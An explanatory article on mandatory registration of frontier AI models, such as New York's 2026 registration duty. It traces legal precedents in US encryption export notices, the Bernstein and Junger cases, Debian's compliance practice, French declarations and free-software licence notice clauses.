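# Mandatory registration of frontier AI model releases and its legal precedents

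## What a registration duty requires

New York State requires the largest AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to register with a state office by 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a spokesperson gave no details of how officials will act against a company that does not register.

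A register is a central list of products, firms or people that a public body keeps so that officials, and sometimes the public, know what exists and who is responsible for it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) argues for national registers of the most capable AI models and points out that such lists are common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps them for food facilities, drug makers and medical devices. A European Union regulation known as REACH requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. McKernon and colleagues want governments to know roughly as much about AI as they already do about these industries.

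Unlike food and chemicals, an AI model is software, which its maker can publish, copy and send abroad much like a text. States have long demanded information about encryption programs, printed books, the members of associations and the customers of businesses. Those demands drew objections about speech, privacy and anonymity that seldom arise when food or chemical producers have to register. Whether the same objections apply to AI models depends a good deal on exactly what the state demands.

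### Five duties under one word

People use "registration" for at least five different obligations, and an objection that is strong against one of them may be weak against another.

- A notice duty obliges someone to tell an authority about a release, past or planned. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers to notify the US government of models above a certain size of training run.
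- A registration duty puts someone on an official list, often as a condition of acting lawfully. A facility that handles food for American consumers must register with the FDA.
- A deposit duty obliges someone to hand over a copy. In many countries a publisher must send each new book to a national library.
- A recipient report names the people who received the thing or have access to it. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must give the US Federal Select Agent Program the names of those who can get at them.
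- An approval requirement, also called licensing or preclearance, forbids release until an authority consents. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States before the FDA has approved it.

Real laws combine these requirements. The Select Agent Program has both a register of laboratories and recipient reports, and also requires inspections and background checks on key staff.

The most legally important distinction is between registration and approval. They are easy to confuse because both can make it unlawful to proceed without paperwork, but a developer satisfies a registration duty by filing, while an approval requirement lets an official refuse. New York imposes a registration duty. Its statute, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from operating in the state without a current statement on file, but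 the developer complies by filing and paying its share of the office's costs, and the section includes no step at which the office judges a model. US courts call a legal bar on speech before publication a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional, so if a model counts as speech, the constitutionality of a requirement may depend heavily on whether an official can refuse.

McKernon and colleagues also have a practical reason for separating registration from licensing. They argue that licensing works in mature industries where regulators understand the risks and the remedies, and that AI met neither condition in 2024. They wanted a register that mostly collects information developers already have. Still, a register can gradually turn into an approval system without any change in the law, for instance if the office can reject a filing as incomplete and takes months to do so.

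### Questions to ask of any duty

Within each kind, the burden varies greatly, depending mostly on who must file, what the filing must cover, whether it is due before or after release, which authority receives it, whether the public can read it, who else can, and what happens to someone who does not file.

The rule on who must file determines whether developers can still release models anonymously. McKernon and colleagues would require a "legally recognizable entity" behind every qualifying model, with a registered address and emergency contact details. A company already has these, but a loose group of volunteers working under pseudonyms would have to form a legal entity and put a name to it.

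A registration duty can attach to the developer, with one filing covering all its models, or to each model separately. Model versions complicate the second approach, though it sounds more precise. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty went by that name. An entry for every variant would overwhelm both the developer and the office, while a single entry for the family would soon be out of date. The FDA has met the same problem with medicines. It lets one entry cover products with the same active ingredient that differ only in dose, and requires a new entry when the drug enters the body in a different way.

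Timing also differs by industry. In the United States, drug companies register a new drug before clinical trials begin, pesticide makers register before manufacture, and regulators review nuclear plants from the design stage. China gives providers of certain algorithms ten days after publication to register. For AI models, an early filing gives officials time to prepare, but the developer cannot yet describe what the model can do and may never release it. A late filing leaves some risks uncovered, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it if a thief copies it or the developer loses control of it during testing. McKernon and colleagues favor registration before public release, but concede that in the long run governments should also have visibility into development.

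A confidential filing can still have many readers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the New York office share reports of safety incidents with other government bodies at its discretion, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. How much a filing exposes therefore depends on where the first agency can send it and under what limits.

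The usual penalty for failing to register is a fine. McKernon and colleagues also propose requiring business customers to check that a model is registered before using it, so that an unregistered developer loses sales. This works on a company that depends on selling access, but has much less effect on someone who gives a model away.

### Frontier models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have instead used a measurable criterion, the amount of computation used to train the model.

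A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with roughly random values, run the model on a huge amount of text or other data, and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications, and the total number of these operations is the training compute. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run or alter the model without repeating the training, which is why laws on AI security focus so heavily on the weights.

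New York sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform that many. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues knew of no model that had reached the threshold. The largest they could find was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which they cited an estimate of about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. By November 2026, The Paypers had named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register.

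Under the New York definition, a frontier model must meet the compute threshold and also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. A frontier developer is a person who has used that much compute or intends to, so a company can become one when it starts a training run, before it has a model to release. This wording seems to exclude a programmer who downloads somebody else's frontier model and adapts it slightly, but the statute does not say so explicitly, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises businesses that fine-tune models to examine their position closely.

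A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. In New York, only large frontier developers have to register. Smaller ones must still report serious safety incidents and publish a short report when they release a model.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. Developers know roughly how much they will use in advance, because they have to buy or rent the machines, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Tests of dangerous capabilities would target the risk directly, but McKernon and colleagues judged them too immature in 2024 to serve as the trigger. They suggested adding model size and the quantity of training data as further proxies.

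All of these proxies are inaccurate in known ways. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. The 2023 executive order accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

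### Three forms of release

The New York statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The definition covers three quite different arrangements, and the developer's choice among them determines how much it knows about who has its model.

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud provider, and users send requests over the internet. The developer largely decides how much to collect about its users, such as account names, payment details, network addresses and the text of each request. It can also close an account or withdraw the model. It may know less about users who reach the model through another business. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on the model, the developer's customer is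 the bank, and the developer may not be able to tell who is typing.

A developer can also give the weights under contract to named partners, such as a cloud company or a government laboratory. It then knows who received a copy, so a recipient report would be short and accurate on the day of filing. But the partner runs the model on its own machines, and the developer learns of further users, further copies or a theft only if the partner reports them.

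An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights from the internet, but it need not include anything else. McKernon and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 model but not the training data or code, which is why many people prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" for such models. The hosting site may log addresses or require an account, but anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on, so after a few days nobody could list everyone who has one. The developer also cannot take the model back. If someone discovers a dangerous capability in a hosted model, the company running it can shut off access until it has a fix, but McKernon and colleagues point out that open weights have no single point of access to shut. They conclude that regulators will need to know how open each model is, and may come to demand stricter proof of safety before an open release.

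Any developer can therefore meet a duty to give notice of a release, whatever form the release takes. If the duty is to name every recipient, a developer with a few partners can meet it almost fully, a hosted service can meet it in part, and an open-weight developer cannot meet it at all.

### What registration is for, and the interests against it

The most basic purpose of registration is to let governments know which models exist. McKernon and colleagues complained in 2024 that governments depended on whatever AI companies chose to tell them, and could hardly foresee problems in systems they had never heard of. Registration also gives officials someone to call. If a model turns out to help people break into hospital networks, officials need a contact they can reach at night more than they need a long technical annex.

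Defence is a more ambitious aim. Officials who learn of a new capability before the public does could warn the operators of vulnerable systems or ask for safeguards. McKernon and colleagues compare this use of the register to disease surveillance, which lets countries respond to an outbreak together. A register could also let investigators trace an incident to a particular model and its maker, much as the FDA's unique identifiers let it follow medical devices through their working lives. Investigators would still need the developer's user records or a recipient report to identify the person who misused the model.

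McKernon and colleagues also hope a register will lay the groundwork for later rules. They deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the uses they list for it include licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches. Anyone who objects to those has a reason to be wary of the register, however little it demands at first.

Several interests weigh against these purposes, including anonymity. Contributors to Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, judge software licences partly by asking whether a dissident hiding from a hostile government could share the program without breaking the terms. A duty to file one's name and address fails that test. Recipients also have an interest in privacy, since a list of who uses a model can reveal a business plan, a line of research or a political affiliation. McKernon and colleagues list "major model clients" among the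 optional items a register might include, although they expect developers to resist disclosing them.

Freedom to publish is at stake whenever a person must deal with the state before releasing something, even if the state cannot refuse. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as a model's design, training methods and data sources. A leak from the register would hurt the company. It could also hurt others, because the details might help a less careful developer build a comparable model.

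The last interest is limiting the burden on developers and the agency. Requirements that are too frequent or too detailed can slow development, and McKernon and colleagues warn that in extreme cases they deter compliance altogether. The agency needs staff who understand the filings, but its budget may be too small to hire them.

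## Notices to the US government about published encryption code

Between January 2000 and March 2021, anyone in the United States could post encryption source code on the internet without an export licence if they emailed the code or its web address to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). The rule created no register, and neither agency had to approve the release or reply to the email. This notice duty covered software that authors gave away to the public, so it is probably the closest American precedent for a duty to report an open-weight release. It replaced a licensing system that three people fought in court for much of the 1990s.

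### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and US law treated it as military equipment. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 the government keeps a Munitions List, which included cryptographic software along with tanks and missiles. Exporting anything on the list required a licence from the State Department. The government restricted encryption exports because strong encryption in foreign hands makes it harder for the NSA to read foreign communications.

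By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and private citizens wanted encryption too, and a competent programmer could write a strong cipher in a few pages of source code, the text that programmers write and read. A program called a compiler turns source code into object code, which computers run and people can hardly read. The government regarded posting code on an open website as a form of export because foreigners could download it.

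In November 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), under much the same rule. Commerce's regulations generally do not cover published information, but BXA made an exception for encryption software, which remained controlled even after the code was published. Clinton's order justified this by citing the software's "functional capacity", meaning that the government objected to what the code could do, not to any ideas in it.

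Anyone could export a printed book of encryption source code anywhere without a licence, but needed one to export the same code on a disk or put it on a website. Walter Landry, a participant in Debian's legal discussions, recalled in *Re: Export Compliance/Customs Information about Debian Software* (2021) that the legality of exporting a printed book was about the only point both sides agreed on.

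### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether it had jurisdiction over *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which has the source code of several ciphers printed at the back. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. He sued, arguing that the distinction between the book and the disk was irrational and that the First Amendment protected the code as speech.

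A federal district court in Washington ruled against Karn in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating it for its effect on intelligence gathering, not for its message. US courts judge such rules by a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. The rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. The judge held that the export rule met this test, and that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government puts on the Munitions List. An appeals court returned the case to the district court in 1997 because Commerce had by then taken over encryption export controls, and did not decide the constitutional question.

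Daniel Bernstein initially won his challenge to the government's licensing of encryption code. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and a C program. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department classed both as munitions, though it later gave up its claim to the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995. The district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing system, as the State Department ran it, was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 it ruled the same way on the system as run by the Commerce Department.

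The parties disputed whether source code is speech, because people can read it and computers can use it. The government argued that source code is more like a machine part than an essay, since anyone can compile it into a working encryption device. Bernstein's side replied that cryptographers read each other's code, and that code states a method more exactly than English can. In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations, and thought it was still useful to readers even though computers could also use it. The majority left open whether object code is speech.

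The panel then applied the law of prior restraint. The Supreme Court allows some systems in which a speaker needs permission, but in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films, it required safeguards. The official must decide within a short, fixed time, the speaker must be able to get a prompt ruling from a court, and the censor must bear the burden of going to court and justifying the refusal. The encryption rules fell well short of these requirements. BXA could refuse a licence whenever it thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that barely limited its discretion. An application that reached the President could wait indefinitely, and the applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal.

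This opinion has no force as precedent, though people still quote it as the one that established that code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the appeal before a larger group of its judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then changed the rules, the rehearing never took place, and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein challenged the revised rules. In 2003, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the provisions he objected to, the court dismissed his suit without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

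Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put some encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he needed a licence for most of them, although he was free to export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained such code. The district court ruled for the government because it considered source code mainly functional. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*. Its ruling, which still stands, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

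Junger did not win on licensing, though. The Sixth Circuit said judges should apply the *O'Brien* test and consider what the code can do, and it sent the case back because the regulations had changed three months earlier. Of the three plaintiffs, only Bernstein persuaded an appeals court that encryption licensing was unconstitutional, and that opinion stood for less than five months.

### What the rulings imply for a bare notice

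All three plaintiffs challenged a system in which officials could refuse permission. None of the courts ruled on a duty merely to notify the government. The Ninth Circuit panel found fault with officials' open-ended discretion, the lack of a final deadline, and the lack of review by a court. These are faults in how officials make decisions, and an official who receives a notice makes no decision. Even if the *Bernstein* opinion were good law today, it would not invalidate a duty only to give notice.

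*Junger* matters more here because, if publishing source code is speech, a notice duty burdens speakers and the government has to justify it. The duty may be unconstitutional even if the government has no power to refuse publication. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not punish a union leader for urging workers to join a union without first registering as an organiser, even though the official who issued organisers' cards had no real discretion. In *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it struck down an Ohio village's rule that people going door to door for a cause must first get a permit, even though permits were free and routinely issued. The Court objected partly because the rule prevented anonymous canvassing and spontaneous speech.

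The encryption notice was milder than either of those rules, since an author could send it at the moment of publication and the regulation did not ask for a name. It would have had a good chance of surviving the *O'Brien* test. But it still depended on the licensing system it had replaced, because code remained under the old controls if its author had not sent the email. If the government had prosecuted someone for posting code without the email, the defendant could have raised Bernstein's argument again, and no appeals court ever had to answer it.

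### How a notice worked

The White House announced a new encryption policy on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion. A draft regulation followed in November. The text, posted by the digital-rights group EFF (1999), would have exempted from licensing "non-commercial source code" that was free of any proprietary commercial agreement or restriction. The exemption was narrow, since nearly all free software comes with a copyright licence that restricts something.

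The final rule, published in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), was more generous. BXA said the change was partly meant to take account of the "open source" approach to software. The release now covered any publicly available source code unless users had to agree to pay a fee or royalty for the right to sell products made with it. BXA said copyright alone did not count as such an agreement. A parallel clause allowed code that did require such an agreement to be exported without review, with the same notice. In October 2000 the department revised the treatment of source code again in the Federal Register (2000) and extended the release to free object code, which mattered to projects that distribute ready-to-run programs.

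The duty to notify the government applied only to public code that contained encryption functions on the Commerce Department's control list. It arose at the first export, which for a programmer at home usually meant uploading the code to a public server.

An author only had to give the internet address of the code or attach a copy. The regulation did not require a description of the cipher, the author's name, a purpose or a list of users. KSSL, a small open-source project, sent its notice on 8 August 2000. Its *BXA Notification* (2000) consists of one sentence followed by the address. The sentence cites the regulation and states that freely available cryptographic source code is being posted on the web. BXA estimated that a notice would take five minutes.

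One copy went to BXA and another to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, an official who worked at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. "ENC" is the label of a set of export permissions for encryption products.

The author had to send the notice "by the time of export", so an email sent at the same time as the upload was enough. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021), a law firm's bulletin, calls this advance notification, which slightly overstates the requirement. There was no waiting period, and BXA did not review the code. By contrast, companies with ordinary commercial encryption products had to submit them for technical review and could generally start exporting 30 days after BXA received a complete request, unless BXA told them otherwise.

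BXA at first required a notice only for the initial export. Under the later wording, an author who had sent a copy of the code had to send another every time the encryption functions changed, while an author who had sent a web address had to write again only if the address changed.

BXA stated that people who used the code after the initial export did not have to give notice, and the author did not have to find out who they were. The author could not knowingly send the code to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, but BXA accepted that posting code where anyone could download it did not mean the author knew that someone in those countries had downloaded it. BXA was much stricter about some other encryption downloads, requiring the website to check each foreign visitor's internet address for signs of a foreign government and each visitor to declare that the software was not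 for a government's use.

These exemptions made the rule workable for free software because its developers, like those of open-weight models, can say where the code is but not who has a copy.

The penalty for not sending the notice was indirect but potentially severe. The notice was a condition of release from export control, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, so code published without it stayed controlled. Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption* says that code with encryption functions often remained subject to licensing until its author sent the email. Controlled encryption software needs a licence or some other exception for every destination except Canada, according to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*. A programmer who published such code but forgot the email had therefore, in law, exported it without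 a licence.

### Debian's practice

In the 1990s Debian, a large software project, kept encryption programs in a separate archive on servers outside the United States so that nobody would export them from the country. Users had to download part of their system from this second archive, and the developers wanted to merge the two once the 2000 rule seemed to allow it.

Debian's developers first took legal advice from Roszel Thomsen, an export lawyer, who answered their questions in July 2001. In *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive*, Thomsen (2001) described his answers as a general guideline and recommended that exporters get their own advice. The developers then spent some months changing the software that runs the archive. In early 2002 they added OpenSSL, OpenSSH and GnuPG, which secure web traffic, remote logins and email, according to their message on the Linux news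 site LWN.

The first notice, Debian's *Unrestricted Encryption Source Code Notification*, was a letter to the Commerce Department covering the whole archive. It described Debian as a group of individuals whose work is coordinated by a non-profit company, Software in the Public Interest. The letter gave the archive's address, which would stay the same as the contents changed. It was sent in advance, stating that the listed software did not yet include cryptographic functions.

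After that, Debian sent another notice for each new package (a program prepared for installation). The standard text describes the notice as a one-time notification that also covers later updates to the same software, so Debian did not report new versions. Because the notice was tied to a location, the rule mostly avoided the problem that AI registers have with versions.

Debian soon automated the notices. In *Re: Crypto export* (2013), Joerg Jaspert, one of the archive's administrators, explained to a colleague that the archive software produced one email for every new package it accepted. By 2013, at the agency's request, Debian was storing these emails in its own mailbox instead of sending them to the government, and would hand them over if anyone asked. A participant in the discussion called this "crazy as in insane". Landry also remembered that the agency had asked Debian to stop sending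 letters, though he was less sure of the details and thought the letters had gone out with every update.

Jaspert's account is more reliable, since he helped to run the system. If he was right, the agency had turned a duty to notify into a duty to keep records, at least for Debian, a very prolific sender. Officials who wanted to know about new encryption software could learn little from messages about every package in an operating system, since most packages had nothing to do with encryption. Debian had good reason to send unnecessary emails, which did it no harm, because missing a required one could mean an illegal export.

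### Objections to the notice

Most of the complaints came from people who were willing to send the email but worried about the rules and penalties surrounding it. *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, published by FindLaw, criticised the "intimidating complexity" of the 2000 rules and the constant threat of sanctions, and suggested that both suited the government's purposes. It still considered the exception for source code useful. Unlike a company that can pay a lawyer to find the right clause, a volunteer who writes a chat program on weekends may not know that export law applies to it. BXA's five-minute estimate does not include the time needed to find that out.

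The regulation required a notice to state where the code was, but not who had written it. An email from an account under a pseudonym would therefore seem to have satisfied the text, though an author hiding from the US government would have had to trust that the NSA could not trace it. In practice people tended to identify themselves. Ashok Nadkarni, who distributes a version of the Tcl programming language for Windows, published his own filing in *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software*. The filing contains far more than the code's address. It gives his name as the point of contact, the product's classification under the export rules, and the source of each component with encryption functions, including three that come from other projects. A careful person would want his name on a notice because he might one day have to prove that he sent it.

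A mirror is a server that keeps a copy of a project's files so that users can download them from nearby. Volunteers, universities and companies run Debian's mirrors in many countries, and many of them would probably have dropped the encryption packages if each mirror had needed its own notice. In *Crypto software to be included into main Debian distribution*, Debian told the operators that, according to its legal advice, one notice from the project covered the master archive and every mirror. It also suggested that they might block downloads from embargoed countries as a show of good faith, although the regulation did not require this for this kind of code.

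Some contributors doubted the advice. In a February 2002 thread, *WARNING: Crypto software to be included into main Debian distribution*, Landry questioned whether it was legal to export the code in several steps, from one country to the next. Anthony Towns, a Debian developer, answered that a specialist lawyer saw no difficulty. Branden Robinson then asked whether the lawyer had been acting for Debian when he said so, and Towns could not really clarify. Debian, a collection of individuals with no legal department, was asking people in dozens of countries to rely on an opinion that its author had told them to treat as general guidance.

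Uploading to foreign servers also caused trouble. Debian at one point moved an upload server to Canada, and *Re: US government notification of new crypto package?* (Morrissey, 2010) quotes Steve Langasek, a developer, pointing out that any American who used it was now exporting software. The upload itself may have been harmless, because Canada is the only destination for which encryption needs no licence. But the server then distributed the package worldwide, and the contributor had to work out whether Debian's notice would arrive in time.

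OpenSSL, whose developers worked largely outside the United States, made its contributors responsible for sending the notices. According to a message in *Debian Crypto Export*, the project wanted each patch (a proposed change to the code) to go to the US agencies before it reached the developers. OpenSSL's own instructions required this only for contributions from the United States, so an American with a bug fix had to write to the NSA before sending it to the project.

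It is unknown how much software the rule deterred people from publishing, because the record consists mainly of mailing-list messages by people who complied. A programmer who gave up on publishing would have had little reason to write to Debian about it.

### The government's reasons

The January 2000 rule was based on a three-part policy: technical review of encryption products before sale, simpler reports after export, and a process for examining sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. BXA said the interests involved were law enforcement, national security, privacy and electronic commerce. It did not explain what officials would do with the web addresses they received.

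The notices most likely served to let the NSA find new encryption software early and study it. A web address or a copy of the code is enough for that, but neither could help the government control who obtained the code. Commerce acknowledged this for compiled code in 2011, when it removed most publicly available encryption object code from the export rules. Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* quotes Commerce's explanation that such software is by definition available for download by any end user. Source code on a public website is just as available, but Commerce kept its notice requirement for another ten years.

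This position is reasonable if the notice was meant to inform the agency, which can want to know about software whose spread it cannot stop. But the agency then needs to read what it receives, and its request to Debian suggests that it did not read everything.

### The reduction of 2021

On 29 March 2021, BXA, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dropped the notice requirement for most published encryption source code (*Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). It estimated that the number of such notices would fall by 80 percent. BIS said it aimed to reduce the burden on exporters "while still fulfilling U.S. national security and foreign policy objectives". It did not mention free speech or the cases of the 1990s.

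The 80 percent figure is a forecast, and BIS did not say how many notices it had been getting. It gave more detail about a related change to the reports that companies file on mass-market products. Three quarters of those filings were entirely about mass-market goods, and BIS estimated that 80 percent of the products in them used standard encryption, so removing those products would cut the filings by 60 percent (0.75 × 0.80). BIS probably reached the source code figure similarly, by assuming that about four in five notices concerned standard encryption. Elsewhere in the same document, it said the remaining notices would apply to a "small percentage" of public software, which is hard to reconcile with one in five.

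Notice is still required for "non-standard cryptography". The regulation defines this as encryption that uses proprietary or unpublished methods, including methods that no recognised international standards body has adopted and that nobody has otherwise published. In *Spring Cleaning* (2021), the law firm Goodwin says that open-source code that calls on a closed, proprietary encryption tool still requires an emailed notice. If a programmer invents a cipher and publishes the full source code, the method arguably becomes a published one, which would remove the need for notice, though a cautious programmer would send it anyway.

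For code that does need a notice, the old mechanics continue. The author emails the address or a copy to BIS and the NSA, and sends a fresh copy when the encryption functions change. Everyone else has nothing to do. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current text, publicly available source code with standard encryption is outside the export rules from the moment of publication, even if companies must pay a royalty to build products with it. Closed products with non-standard encryption are still far more heavily regulated. They generally need a formal classification request and sometimes a licence or half-yearly reports, as *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes. (Some of the reports on encryption sales also name customers, which is a much more intrusive demand.)

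BIS drew a sensible line for a notice meant to inform officials. They may learn something from a method they have never seen, but they learn nothing from another program that uses a public standard the NSA has already studied. BIS took 21 years to adopt this threshold, which would have spared Debian almost all of its emails had it applied from the beginning.

### The French declaration

France has required more than the United States did. Its 2004 law on confidence in the digital economy allowed people to use encryption without restriction, but required suppliers to file a declaration before providing or importing an encryption product in France. Products that only verify identity or check that data has not changed are exempt. Suppliers file declarations with the Prime Minister's services, in practice ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and a 2007 decree set the deadline at one month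 before the product is supplied. Exports can require authorisation, not just a declaration.

The supplier must also keep a technical description and the source code, and provide them to the French authorities on request. Because of the one-month delay, suppliers cannot publish first and notify the government by email soon afterward, as is the practice in the United States. Failure to declare carries up to a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros.

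Article 30 of the law, which creates the duty, contains no general exception for free software. The government can exempt categories of product by decree, based on their technical characteristics or conditions of use. A French volunteer who gives away an encryption program therefore has to check whether it fits an exempt category, whereas an American using a standard cipher has been able to rely on publication alone since 2021.

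## Free-software licences that required notice or copies

Debian sent the US government a notice for each new encryption package, but its contributors reject programs whose licences require a notice to the author. Debian's *DFSG and Software License FAQ (Draft)*, a guide to how they judge licences, lists "you must send your patch to me" among the conditions that make a program non-free. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), founded by Richard Stallman to promote software that anyone may run, study, change and share, takes a similar position. The free-software groups argued for more than a decade about duties that required only notice, which the courts of the 1990s never had to rule on.

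The notice and copy requirements in free-software licences are private conditions, not laws. People generally need the copyright owner's permission to copy or change a program. A licence gives that permission on conditions, and someone who breaks a condition can lose the permission. Because a free-software licence comes with every copy, its conditions bind people in any country, even if they have never dealt with the owner.

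### Apple's licence of 1999

In March 1999 Apple published version 1.0 of the Apple Public Source License (Apple, 1999), which covered parts of its Mac operating system. People could modify the code for their own research and development without telling anyone, though they had to keep a dated record of their changes. Stricter conditions applied to anyone who "deployed" the code, which Apple defined as any use or distribution outside research and development. A university that fixed a bug and ran the result on its own mail server would therefore have deployed a modified version, even if it never distributed a copy.

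The university then had to post its modified source code online for at least twelve months, or for as long as it used the code if that was longer. It also had to fill in a form on Apple's website to tell Apple and others where to find the changes. If it did not comply and did not fix the breach within 30 days of becoming aware of it, it lost the licence and had to stop using the code and destroy its copies.

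Stallman responded within days. His commentary, *The Problems with older versions of the Apple Public Source License (APSL)*, which the FSF still hosts, lists three "fatal flaws". People had to publish their changes even if they used a modified version only privately, and they had to notify one particular organisation, Apple. Apple could also withdraw the licence whenever somebody alleged that the code infringed a patent or copyright.

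Stallman was less sure than this list suggests that the notice requirement was a fatal flaw. In *Apple and Open Source*, a message sent to a mailing list on 25 March, Stallman (1999) wrote that forcing people to publish changes the public was not using violated "an essential privacy right". He wrote that the duty to notify a specific party was "perhaps not fatal, but I have a bad feeling about it". He gave no reason, and the Foundation left the notice requirement on its list of fatal flaws.

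Bruce Perens, who had led the drafting of Debian's guidelines, raised the more practical objection in *The Apple Public Source License* that the notice had to go through one particular address on Apple's website. He thought Apple was unlikely to disappear soon, but free software can outlast the company that wrote it.

Apple (1999) issued version 1.1 of its licence in April. Deployers now had to "inform others" through the web form "if available", so the duty would lapse if the page was taken down. Apple replaced its power to end the licence after an infringement claim with a power to suspend it until a court or agency had settled the claim. The Foundation thought suspension had the same bad effects as termination and still rejected the licence.

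In version 1.2, Apple (2001) removed the notice requirement and let individuals keep changes private if they used them only for personal, non-commercial purposes. Organisations still had to publish the modified versions they used internally, and the FSF withheld its approval for that reason alone. In August 2003, the FSF accepted version 2.0 as a free-software licence after working on the text with Apple's lawyers. Writing on Apple's behalf, Prabhakar (2003) explained in *Apple Public Source License 2.0 submitted for OSI approval* that companies could now keep internal modifications private too. Under Apple (2003), developers have to disclose source code only after giving the modified program to others or using it to provide them with an online service, and they may limit disclosure to those people.

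Apple dropped the notice requirement more than two years before it dropped the requirement to publish internal changes. The notice was probably of little use to Apple, since anyone who had to publish their changes on the web was not hiding them.

### The Foundation's rules on notice and export

The FSF's *What is Free Software?* sets out the general principle that people may run a program for any purpose without having to communicate about it with the developer or anyone else. They may also make changes and use them privately "without even mentioning that they exist". If they publish their changes, a licence should not require them to notify anyone in particular, or in any particular way.

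The Foundation does allow some duties that come close to a notice. A licence may require someone who has distributed a modified version to send a copy to a previous developer who asks for one. The Foundation accepts this because people remain free to decide whether to distribute their version at all. That distinction is weak, because people can also avoid a duty to give notice on publication by not publishing. A better one is that someone with a duty to answer requests need do nothing until asked. The Foundation also lets licences require people to identify their changes as their own, so its principle protects private use much more firmly than anonymity.

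The Free Software Foundation has a separate rule for export controls. It accepts that software developers cannot override a government's export law, but says they must refuse to make obeying that law a condition of the licence, unless the law is trivial for free software. This is because US export law binds people under US jurisdiction, while a licence with such a condition also binds a programmer in Brazil who wants to send a copy to a friend in Cuba. Apple's first licence had this kind of clause. It allowed use and export only as US law authorised, and required every user to warrant that they were not a national or resident of an embargoed country. Apple dropped the clause in version 1.1.

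A licence may still mention that export laws exist. Debian's FAQ likewise recommends a warning instead of a condition, on the ground that a copyright licence should not restate what is legal in a particular country. The rule concerns what a copyright owner may demand. It does not settle whether a government may require a notice under its own law, so Debian could comply with the US encryption rule without contradicting itself.

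### The castaway and the dissident

The Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) are the criteria a program must meet before Debian will include it. They do not mention notices, so contributors to debian-legal, the project's mailing list for licence questions, used imaginary cases to work out what the guidelines imply.

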